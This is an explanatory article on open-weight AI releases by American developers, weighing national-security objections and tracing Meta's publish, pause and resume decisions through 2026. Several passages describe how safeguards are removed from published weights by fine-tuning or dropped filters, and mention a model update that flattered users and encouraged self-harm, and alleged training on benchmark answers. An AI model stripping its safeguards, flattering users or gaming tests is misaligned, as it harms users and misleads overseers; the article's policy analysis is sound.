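# Open-weight AI releases by American developers and the national-security objections to them

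## What is an open-weight model, and what does publishing one give away?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Since 2023, American companies, chiefly Meta and OpenAI, have released powerful models this way, and rivals of the United States can download them too. Officials of two US administrations have endorsed the practice. Most of the strongest American models remain closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through the developer's or a partner's service.

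There are two kinds of security objection to publication, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, gave each a chapter in a July 2024 report on open weights. The first is that publication strengthens rivals. *Geopolitical Considerations* covers the concern that hostile countries could build on American models and so undercut US export controls, the rules that keep advanced chips from them. The second is that publication equips attackers. *Public Safety* covers non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and hackers who want to automate the search for software flaws.

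Someone who expected advanced AI to decide which country dominates militarily ought to take the first objection very seriously. What companies publish, and what officials let them publish, is therefore some evidence of whether they believe this. The strength of that evidence depends on what others can get from a published file, which is more than a skeptic might guess in some respects and much less in others.

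### What is in the file

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers that determine the result. NTIA's *Background* chapter explains that the weights come from training, in which the developer shows the model a vast number of examples. They are stored as an ordinary computer file. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open language models, in August 2025. It has about 117 billion weights, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the file takes up 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a memory stick. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

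The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, places AI models on a scale of openness. The scale begins with models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next are models offered through an app or a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers adapt a model on those servers without seeing its weights. All of these models count as closed. Next are open-weight models, whose weights are published, such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A few projects also publish the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

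Most downloadable models are not "open source", although journalists and companies often call them that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, and most developers publish neither. This matters a lot for scientific transparency but less for security, because the weights and a little software to run them are enough to use and change the model.

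### What a rival gets

The most obvious gain for a foreign laboratory or army that downloads gpt-oss-120b is that it doesn't have to pay for the training. OpenAI's training run took 2.1 million hours on the H100, a data-center processor made by Nvidia, or about three months on a thousand of them running around the clock. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, the run would cost a little over $4 million. That is a small sum for a state and far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give as the cost of developing a leading model. But the $4 million excludes salaries, failed experiments and the research on OpenAI's stronger private models, whose training methods the company reused. How much the recipient saves depends on what it could have built alone. An army with no AI researchers would save a great deal, while a laboratory that already has an equally good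 model would save very little.

Publishing a model's weights also gives its users privacy. Every request to a closed service goes through the company, which can log it, look for patterns of abuse, ask who the customer is and close the account. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer can't see how they use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of visibility among the risks of misuse, even though its co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights. For an army, privacy may be worth more than the saved training cost. It can install the model on a network with no outside connection, feed it secret documents and go on using it during a war with the country that made it. Ordinary firms value privacy too. In American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI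 Debate*, AT&T gives control over its data as one reason for moving about a quarter of its AI use to open models.

The recipient can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it. This means training the finished model further to alter what it does, at a small fraction of the original training cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, and an army might use its manuals and procedures.

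Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Filters are separate programs, so whoever runs the model can leave them off. Refusals are trained into the weights, but fine-tuning on enough examples will undo them, and thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests, and some have removed them through the fine-tuning that developers sell as a service. But the developer of a closed model can notice the weakness and fix it for everyone at once.

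A published model can also be used for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to give it some of the same skill. A laboratory can attempt this with a closed model by buying answers in bulk, but the seller may notice the traffic and block it. A laboratory that has the weights on its own machines can generate as many answers as its hardware allows. Distillation helps only where the published model does something better than the laboratory's own.

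Lastly, a developer that publishes weights also has to publish a description of the network they belong to, because the weights are useless without it. OpenAI disclosed that gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, each with 128 "experts", small sub-networks of which only four work on any given fragment of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives the corresponding figures as 93 layers and 896 experts, 16 of them active at a time, along with the type of calculation in each layer and the format of the numbers. Competitors can study these design choices and copy the ones that work. Developers of closed models usually keep them secret.

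### What stays behind

OpenAI disclosed little about the data used to train gpt-oss-120b. It said the text ran to trillions of word fragments, mostly in English, with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, and that it had filtered out some hazardous material. It published neither the data nor the training code. A recipient can therefore run and alter the model, but cannot repeat the process that produced it, either at the original scale or at ten times that scale.

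Publishing a model's weights does not give away the developer's next model. The published file is a snapshot, and the knowledge in gpt-oss-120b stops at June 2024, fourteen months before its release. The recipient can connect the model to a search engine or fine-tune it on newer material, but gets the developer's later discoveries only if the developer publishes again.

Anyone who downloads a model also needs a computer that can run it. For small models this is rarely an obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-120b needs a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. In *Kimi K3* (2026), however, Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators (the specialized processors on which AI models run) joined by fast connections.

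The 64 is a recommendation for efficiency, however, and the model will run on less. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind a widely used program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. On 80-gigabyte chips, it would take 20 just to hold the file. The sparse design does not reduce the memory needed. Only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights are used for any one fragment of text, but the next fragment may need different experts, so all the weights have to be in memory.

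Hardware on this scale is out of reach for hobbyists but easy for a government to obtain. Tse and colleagues likewise conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But a state may want to run many copies. Eight processors cannot serve a hundred thousand analysts and programmers, and a country that wants the model in every ministry and headquarters needs so many chips that export controls can still affect its supply.

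Smaller users can rent computing power from a cloud company, which can cut off their service. This restores some of the control lost when the model was published. NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, and that this affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work.

### Why a release is final

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, one closed and one open-weight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It cannot withdraw the open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same way. Users download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and those copies would still work even if OpenAI and Hugging Face deleted theirs. OpenAI wrote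 in the model card that it would be unable to "revoke access" after release.

Removing a model from the big websites hinders casual users, as Bengio and colleagues note. But determined users can still get the file from anyone who kept a copy. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

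A developer can publish a model's weights at any time but can never take them back, so waiting preserves both options. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies the public release of weights as the critical point and concludes that this makes everything a developer does beforehand more important. One difficulty is that the developer must consider present uses and also guess what people will be able to do with the weights in two or three years, with better fine-tuning methods and better tools attached.

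Licenses do little to change this. Most published weights come with legal terms, which vary in strictness. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license. Moonshot's license for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. A large company will probably comply with such a term because it has assets and customers and can be sued. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as proof of how little such terms can be enforced. To stop them, Meta would have had to learn of the use, identify a defendant and find a court with jurisdiction over the Chinese military.

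### Lag and marginal risk

Nearly every argument about open weights involves lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. If a company releases a closed model in January and an open model released in September matches it, the lag is eight months. Published estimates range from a few months to nearly two years, depending on the task and the date. When the lag is long, the published weights give away what the best closed models could do some time ago, and developers of closed models keep a head start.

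The measure is rough because an open model may catch up in programming and still trail in other work. Developers also often have stronger models that they have not released, and in those cases the lag between release dates understates the real gap.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed weights, from other technology such as search engines or much smaller models, and from weights that are already public.

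The last comparison matters most in disputes about American releases. If a rival can already download an equally good model elsewhere, one more release adds little to its strength. OpenAI reasoned this way about biological weapons before it published gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model for harm, as an attacker might, and found that existing open models scored nearly as well on most of the tests without such fine-tuning.

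The reasoning is sound for a single release but weaker for a long series of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in danger can add up. If each of ten models is slightly more dangerous than the one before, each passes the test, but the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. Each time developers publish a model, they raise the baseline for judging the next. NTIA, which adopted the framework, cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its developer has published it.

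## How could a release show what its maker believes about AI's strategic value?

Companies rarely say how they think AI will affect the balance of military power, and when they do, they may be saying what officials or investors want to hear. Their decisions about which models to release are a useful check on these statements, since a company that expects the leader in AI to dominate the world should hesitate to give everyone its best model. But these decisions are easy to overinterpret, because companies have many other reasons to publish a model or keep it closed.

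The argument depends on the difference between two beliefs about AI's strategic value. One, the superweapon view, is that the leader in advanced AI could gain a decisive and lasting military advantage. The other, the general-purpose view, is that AI resembles electricity or computing and a country gains from it mainly by using it widely, so being the only one with the best model matters much less.

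### The superweapon view

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives one of the fullest statements of the superweapon view. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, has since had to decide at Meta whether to publish weights. The three think comparisons with electricity understate AI's danger, and they prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology.

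"Superintelligence Strategy" describes two degrees of advantage a state could gain from AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat the nuclear deterrent, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down the missiles.

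A small lead could grow into a monopoly if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A laboratory that automated its research six months before its rivals would make as much progress in those six months as previously took five years.

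*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the hands-off strategy, which includes letting American companies go on publishing advanced weights, neither credible nor coherent. But its main objection to published weights is the risk of terrorism. It proposes an international ban on publishing models as capable as an expert virologist, and questions whether the United States can keep its weights from China at all. It argues that securing the laboratories against a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away many researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. To prevent any state from gaining a monopoly on advanced AI, the paper relies on the threat that rivals would sabotage a project that came close.

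So even these three don't expect secrecy to keep the weights from China, the main rival. Someone who thinks China will steal them anyway has less to lose by publishing them, at least as far as China is concerned.

### The general-purpose view

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, wrote that AI seemed much more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has built a theory of national power on this kind of comparison. Wellisz (2024), reviewing Ding's book in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, concludes from it that no single country can monopolize a technology like AI, and that broad adoption matters more than exclusive control of the latest inventions. In an interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding calls the contest a "diffusion marathon",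 in which countries work AI into their economies over decades.

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) applies the theory to militaries. It defines a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has uses in a wide range of sectors, and brings its full benefits only once related technologies have changed to suit it. The paper compares how Britain and Russia adopted two technologies up to the First World War: electricity, which meets all three conditions, and the submarine, which does not.

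Russia nearly kept up in submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. In the Baltic, its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank 15 in total. Russia fell far behind in electricity, which needed engineers and manufacturers throughout the economy. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt its messages, so the Germans learned its marching orders. They took 100,000 prisoners. The comparison is strong because general backwardness can't easily explain why the same country did so much better with one technology than the other, but Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that it is a single case.

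They add that an army has not adopted electricity just because it has acquired a dynamo. A downloaded model is a bit like that dynamo, because it works but the army still needs many engineers to fit it into its logistics, intelligence and communications. If that is right, publishing a model gives a rival much less power than the superweapon view implies.

Someone who holds the general-purpose view may also think that publishing models benefits the country. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train leading models and will build on open ones, and that the country that supplies those models will earn the commercial returns and influence technical standards.

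The two views may disagree most deeply over whether AI can do the work of adoption itself. Dynamos could not train electricians, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect large numbers of AI agents to rival a skilled workforce. If they do, a country with plenty of chips could make up for a shortage of engineers. Ding and Dafoe suggested that if AI followed the same timetable as electricity, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The better AI gets at engineering, the less reason there is to expect such a long delay.

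Many people hold neither view in its pure form. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats superintelligence as a serious possibility but expresses doubt that the United States could keep it to itself for long, since Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman ask whether progress will lead to superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight worlds. Someone who expects superintelligence and also expects it to be easy to copy may see little point in keeping weights secret.

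### How openness affects a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that when developers share their code and research as they go, more of them stay close to the leader. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data.

A leader with competitors close behind can't easily slow down. If a powerful new system needs six more months of work before its makers can control it, a laboratory with a year's lead can do the work and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead will fall behind. Safety measures that weaken the system pose the same problem. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which a developer could accept only if no competitor was close.

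Bostrom was writing about code and science. A laboratory that publishes only weights keeps most of its methods secret and so keeps much of its lead. On the superweapon view, however, the lead matters most, and losing even a little of it could be serious. On the general-purpose view, a rival gains little by getting a few months closer to the frontier if adoption takes decades.

### The inference in numbers

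A release is evidence about its maker's beliefs only to the extent that it is more probable under one belief than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. Here it is the probability of the release if the maker holds the general-purpose view, divided by its probability if the maker holds the superweapon view. To update, one multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after the release = odds before the release × likelihood ratio

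The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. It starts from even odds, meaning that an observer thinks the company is equally likely to hold either view.

| What the company does | Probability under the superweapon view | Probability under the general-purpose view | Likelihood ratio | Resulting belief that it holds the general-purpose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
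| Publishes its best model | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 86% |
| Publishes its second-best model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 63% |
| Keeps its best model closed | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 42% |

If the company publishes its best model, the probability that it holds the general-purpose view rises from 50% to 86%, or odds of 6 to 1. Publishing a second-best model raises the probability only to 63%, because a company that holds the superweapon view could quite easily do the same while keeping its stronger model back.

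An observer learns even less when a company keeps its best model closed. The probability that the company sees AI as the new electricity falls only from 50% to 42%, since a company with that view may still prefer to sell AI. Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind when he and Ding published their paper, and Google does not release the weights of its strongest models.

The starting odds matter too. With the same evidence, an observer who began with only a 10% belief that the company held the general-purpose view would end up at 40% after seeing it publish its best model, and would still think the superweapon view more likely.

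Successive releases also may not be independent evidence. If they were, five second-best models would raise an observer's confidence from 50% to 93%. But all five may come from a single business plan, and once the first has revealed that plan, the other four add little.

### What weakens the inference

Profit is the most obvious problem. Bostrom notes that openness helps a developer recruit, because researchers like to publish and build reputations. It can also raise demand for something else the developer sells, as when a software firm gives away a program and charges for support. The company keeps these gains, while any loss of military advantage falls on the whole country. An executive could therefore hold the superweapon view and still publish, just as a factory owner can believe pollution is harmful and keep polluting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prospect of profit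 raises the probability of publishing the best model from 0.05 to 0.20 under the superweapon view, and from 0.30 to 0.50 under the general-purpose view. The release then raises belief in the general-purpose view to 71%, compared with 86% without the profit motive.

A release shows even less when equally good models are already public, because neither belief then gives the developer much reason to hold back. If the probabilities of release under the two beliefs were 0.45 and 0.50, an observer would move only from 50% to 53%. Judging a release therefore requires knowing what else people could download that day, and preferably what the developer thought of those alternatives. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The difference may reflect their testing or caution rather than their views on military power.

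Some developers may think today's models are ordinary products and that a later one will be decisive. Bostrom describes how a project could start open and close at the right moment. If the critical stage is far off, whatever the project publishes now would have spread by then anyway, so it gives up little advantage by being open early. A release in 2023 is therefore stronger evidence of what the company thought about that model than of what it expected of models in 2030. But Bostrom also suggests that early openness could create norms and commitments that make it hard for developers to close later.

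An organization also doesn't have a single belief. Its researchers may want to publish while its sales staff want to charge and its security team wants to wait, and the release shows only who prevailed. Governments can be just as hard to read. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks China's government has yet to decide how to balance the two aims, though some observers took the speech as a firm commitment to open weights. A government that lets companies publish may believe that the models are strategically harmless, or it may be undecided.

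A person can even release a model because they believe AI could be a superweapon. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who argued that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to gain overwhelming power. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely. A release made for this reason is a sign that its maker thinks AI could be decisive, which is the reverse of the usual inference. The motive makes most sense for people who fear any monopoly on AI, and much less for those who want the United States to have one.

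### What each view predicts

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* draws a similar contrast between an arms race, in which secrecy and denial dominate, and a platform race, which depends on adoption. For developers and officials, the two views suggest different conduct in three situations:

| Situation | Superweapon view | General-purpose view |
|---|---|---|
| The best model | The developer keeps the weights and publishes only weaker models or ones that rivals can already match. | The developer publishes when wide use brings it more than sales would. |
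| A capability threshold | The developer stops publishing before its models could give a state a decisive advantage. | The developer keeps publishing, with exceptions for particular dangers. |
| The law | Developers and officials favor limits on publishing the strongest weights. | Developers and officials oppose broad limits and put their effort into skills and adoption. |

When a developer stops releasing models at a capability threshold, how much this reveals about its view of AI's strategic value depends heavily on the capability. Refusing to publish a model with expert virology skills doesn't show whether a company thinks AI can win wars, because an engineered pandemic would be a disaster either way. It is more revealing if the company withholds a model that can automate AI research, the capability that Hendrycks and colleagues expect could turn a small lead into a monopoly.

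A company's position on laws against open releases can help show whether it releases models out of belief or for profit. A company that holds the superweapon view but releases its models to keep up with competitors should welcome a law that stops all of them. If it lobbies against every such law, that is some evidence that it isn't very worried. But a company that sells access to closed models would profit from a law that restricted free competing models, so its support for one is weak evidence of what it believes. A company's position is most informative when it goes against its commercial interest.

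Officials don't profit from releases in the same way, so their choices are more informative in that respect. Chip restrictions, however, fit both views. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend partly on how many chips it has to run AI agents, and someone who believes in wide adoption could reason similarly. An official who blocks chip exports but allows weights to be published may think the number of copies a rival can run matters more than whether it has the weights.

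## Why did Meta publish its models, stop, and start again?

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published its best language models from 2023 to 2025. It kept the next one closed in April 2026, citing safety, and resumed publishing in August. Safety probably explains part of this, but Meta's commercial position fits the dates about as well. The company has shown little sign of fearing that its weights would help China win a war.

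| Date | Model | Largest version, in weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | 65 billion | Approved researchers only, no commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Free, except for companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | As for Llama 2, but users may train other models on its outputs |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 400 billion | As for Llama 3.1, but closed to companies based in the European Union |
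| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Undisclosed | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Muse Model License, free for many developers |

### From a leak to the frontier

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first Llama only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. In Meta's own tests, the largest version rivaled the best models Google had described by then, though OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 that March.

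In June two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, to ask how the company had weighed the risks. They thought Meta should have expected the leak, given how little it had done to prevent one. They worried much more about criminals than about foreign armies, and the dangers they listed included spam, fraud, malware, harassment and violations of privacy. In one of their examples, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone's son begs for money to get out of trouble, but Llama wrote it.

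They seem to have done little to make Meta more cautious. Six weeks later the company published Llama 2, deliberately this time, and allowed commercial use. It held back the 34-billion-weight version because it had not had time to finish safety testing. Llama 2 came close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the day, in general knowledge and school mathematics, but was clearly worse at programming. GPT-4 was far ahead of it. The 700-million-user clause required only a handful of giants, such as Google and Apple, to get Meta's permission to use the model.

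Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was the closest Meta came to publishing the weights of a frontier model. In Meta's own tests, the 405-billion-parameter version was about level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. No Chinese lab had yet published a model as good.

On the same day, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, answering the objection about China. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive, America's adversaries are good at espionage, and most technology companies are badly defended against it. (At two bytes per weight, the 405-billion-parameter version takes up about 810 gigabytes.) He thought that if every American model were closed, a few large companies and the country's adversaries would have the best AI while startups and universities went without. He wanted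 leading companies to publish their models and work closely with the US government and its allies, which he thought would give those governments a lasting first-mover advantage.

Zuckerberg's argument leaves out the difference between theft and publication. Theft takes time, may fail and may yield an old version, while a published file is available to every Chinese laboratory and army unit the same day. The argument also doesn't show which view of AI he held, since *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, likewise expresses doubt that secrecy would work.

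Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that if everyone has models of roughly the same generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check. If he is right, a country's advantage depends on how many chips it has to run the models on, and publishing the weights gives away much less than it otherwise would.

Zuckerberg also predicted, as quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, that Llama models would become "the most advanced in the industry" from 2025, but they did not. When Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, it claimed that the model was only about as good at programming as DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that anyone could already download. Critics accused Meta of training the model on benchmark answers, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company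 DeepLearning.AI. Meta had also announced a far larger version, Behemoth, but did not publish it.

### The pause

Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and publishing it seemed irresponsible. In a July 2025 letter, he suggested that this point might be near. He wrote that Meta had seen its AI systems slowly begin to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight", as The Decoder reported. In the letter, which Fortune (2025) also covered, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

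By then Zuckerberg had rebuilt Meta's AI division. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and made Wang Meta's chief AI officer, then hired researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, launched its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Meta did not release the weights or disclose the model's size or design. Muse Spark scored 52 on a composite index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the two leading models scored 57 and the third 53. It ranked fourth, behind three companies that Meta wanted to catch.

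When Meta launched Muse Spark, it did not present its halt to publishing models as permanent. Zuckerberg promised that day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Wang gave the safety explanation a few weeks later. He began to speak publicly about the model in May, with a long interview on the Core Memory podcast, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. That month he said that Muse Spark had triggered Meta's safety checks and was "not suitable for open sourcing". In June he told Bloomberg that the model had set off warnings early in training, "particularly around bio risk", and that other risks were also elevated, according to Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. He said rival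 laboratories were running into the same problem.

Meanwhile, on July 9, Meta released a stronger closed version, Muse Spark 1.1, together with a programming interface that, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, was the first paid access to its models. On August 5 it released Muse Spark 1.2, also closed.

### The return

Five days later Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights distilled from Muse Spark, and said it would publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on one good consumer graphics card. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 license, which has no user threshold and no list of forbidden uses. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that Meta had never applied such permissive terms to a major model.

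Meta's two August announcements look more like parts of a plan revealed in stages than a sudden reversal, though the company may have settled some details late. In April, Zuckerberg had promised open Muse models, and in July he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, instead reads the five days between the announcements as a sign that Meta abruptly changed course in response to something outside the company. In support of that reading, Meta did not mention open weights at the August 5 launch.

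Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, ten weeks after the closed version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, of which the model uses 42 billion for any one fragment of text. It can take in about a million fragments at once. Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed.

In August, Patience had wondered whether Meta would publish the whole of Muse Spark 1.2 or a reduced variant. Meta seems to have published close to the whole model. A post by Meta engineers, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), describes the open model as the August one with additional safety training. The open model is also built on the same base model as the newer Muse Spark 1.3. So some of the technology Meta published is still current, though Meta withheld the later training that makes 1.3 different.

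### What could Muse Spark Open give away?

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, a title that leaves out the Chinese ones. Its own results table shows why. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, the scores were:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 85.0 |
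| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 83.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba (China) | 82.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (United States) | 76.4 |

Muse Spark Open failed 23.6% of the tasks, more than one and a half times the 15% failed by Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had been public since July. For this kind of work, a Chinese army or laboratory therefore gains almost nothing from Meta's release. The same is true of Russia and Iran, which can also download the Chinese models.

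But Terminal-Bench covers only one kind of work. Meta says its model outperforms the Chinese ones in some cases, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), and in those cases the release could give users better performance than Chinese models already offer. These are most likely tasks with images, sound and video. The original Muse Spark beat the best American models at reading charts, by Meta's figures, and the open version can process audio and video together. An intelligence service might find this useful for sorting thousands of hours of recordings, and a Chinese laboratory could try to distill the skill into its own models.

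Muse Spark's design may be worth more to a rival than its present skills. Meta said that the model matched the largest published Llama 4 using less than a tenth of the computing power in training. Chinese laboratories, which have trouble buying the best American chips, would like to know how. Meta attributes the saving to changes in the network's design, the optimization method, the selection of data and the approach to initial training. Publishing the weights reveals the network's design but keeps the other three changes mostly inside Meta, although a rival's engineers may infer some of them.

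Muse Spark Open also needs less hardware than Kimi K3. Meta says it is the first model of its class to run on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. To fit, its weights must take up little more than a byte each. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would not fit. Each machine can read 1.2 trillion bytes a second, and the model must read about 42 billion bytes for every fragment of text, so the pair could produce at most 30 to 60 fragments a second, which is fast enough for one person or a small team. A small group of attackers could therefore run Muse Spark Open more easily than Kimi K3, but this would give them something new only if neither GLM 5.3 nor Qwen3.8 already runs on similar machines. The lower hardware requirement matters much less to a state, which can buy servers.

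Overall, the October release probably did very little to weaken the United States relative to China. But from July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, until DeepSeek published V3 that December, a Chinese institution that wanted the strongest downloadable model would probably have chosen Meta's. The objection that publication arms China therefore applied most strongly to Meta in the second half of 2024, when Meta was most enthusiastic about publishing.

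### From refusal to release

In May, Wang called Muse Spark unfit for open release, and in October Meta released a later version of it. The two decisions can be consistent, because under Meta's rules a model can qualify for release as a closed product but not for open release.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company revised in April 2026, sets its rules for releasing models. It covers three kinds of catastrophe: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Meta first rates a model without its safeguards. If the model could not contribute substantially to any of the catastrophes Meta has described, it is rated "moderate or lower" and Meta can release it. If it could, it is rated "high", and Meta may release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. At the "critical" level, Meta must also control the risk before it continues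 development.

The safeguards Meta can rely on depend on how it releases a model. When a model is closed, Meta's testers assume that attackers can only send it cleverly worded requests, and the company can add filters, watch for abuse and limit each customer's use. When the weights are public, attackers can also train the model further. Before publishing weights, Meta's staff are therefore supposed to train the model in the dangerous subject themselves, to find out how capable an attacker could make it. On the day it launched the closed Muse Spark, Meta reported strong safeguards in every category it had measured. This is consistent with Wang's warning, because those safeguards included filters that someone who downloaded the model could leave off.

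The one specific change Meta says it made before October was to give Muse Spark Open more safety training, meant to make the model resist misuse without outside filters. Meta then tested the model and announced that it had met the thresholds for release.

How reassuring this is depends on what the new training withstands. In Meta's example of its standard for biology, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of tricks. A model that barely met the second figure would give unsafe answers up to 60% of the time under such attacks. Meta says it may set a higher bar for riskier releases. But even a high refusal rate is little evidence of safety against someone who fine-tunes the refusals away. It matters more whether the refusals survive fine-tuning or, if they don't, whether the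 model is dangerous without them.

Meta put its detailed results in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, and said on October 15 that a full evaluation report would be available soon. Outside experts could therefore find mistakes in the full report only after Meta had released the weights. Meta's framework commits it only to publishing such reports "in a timely manner".

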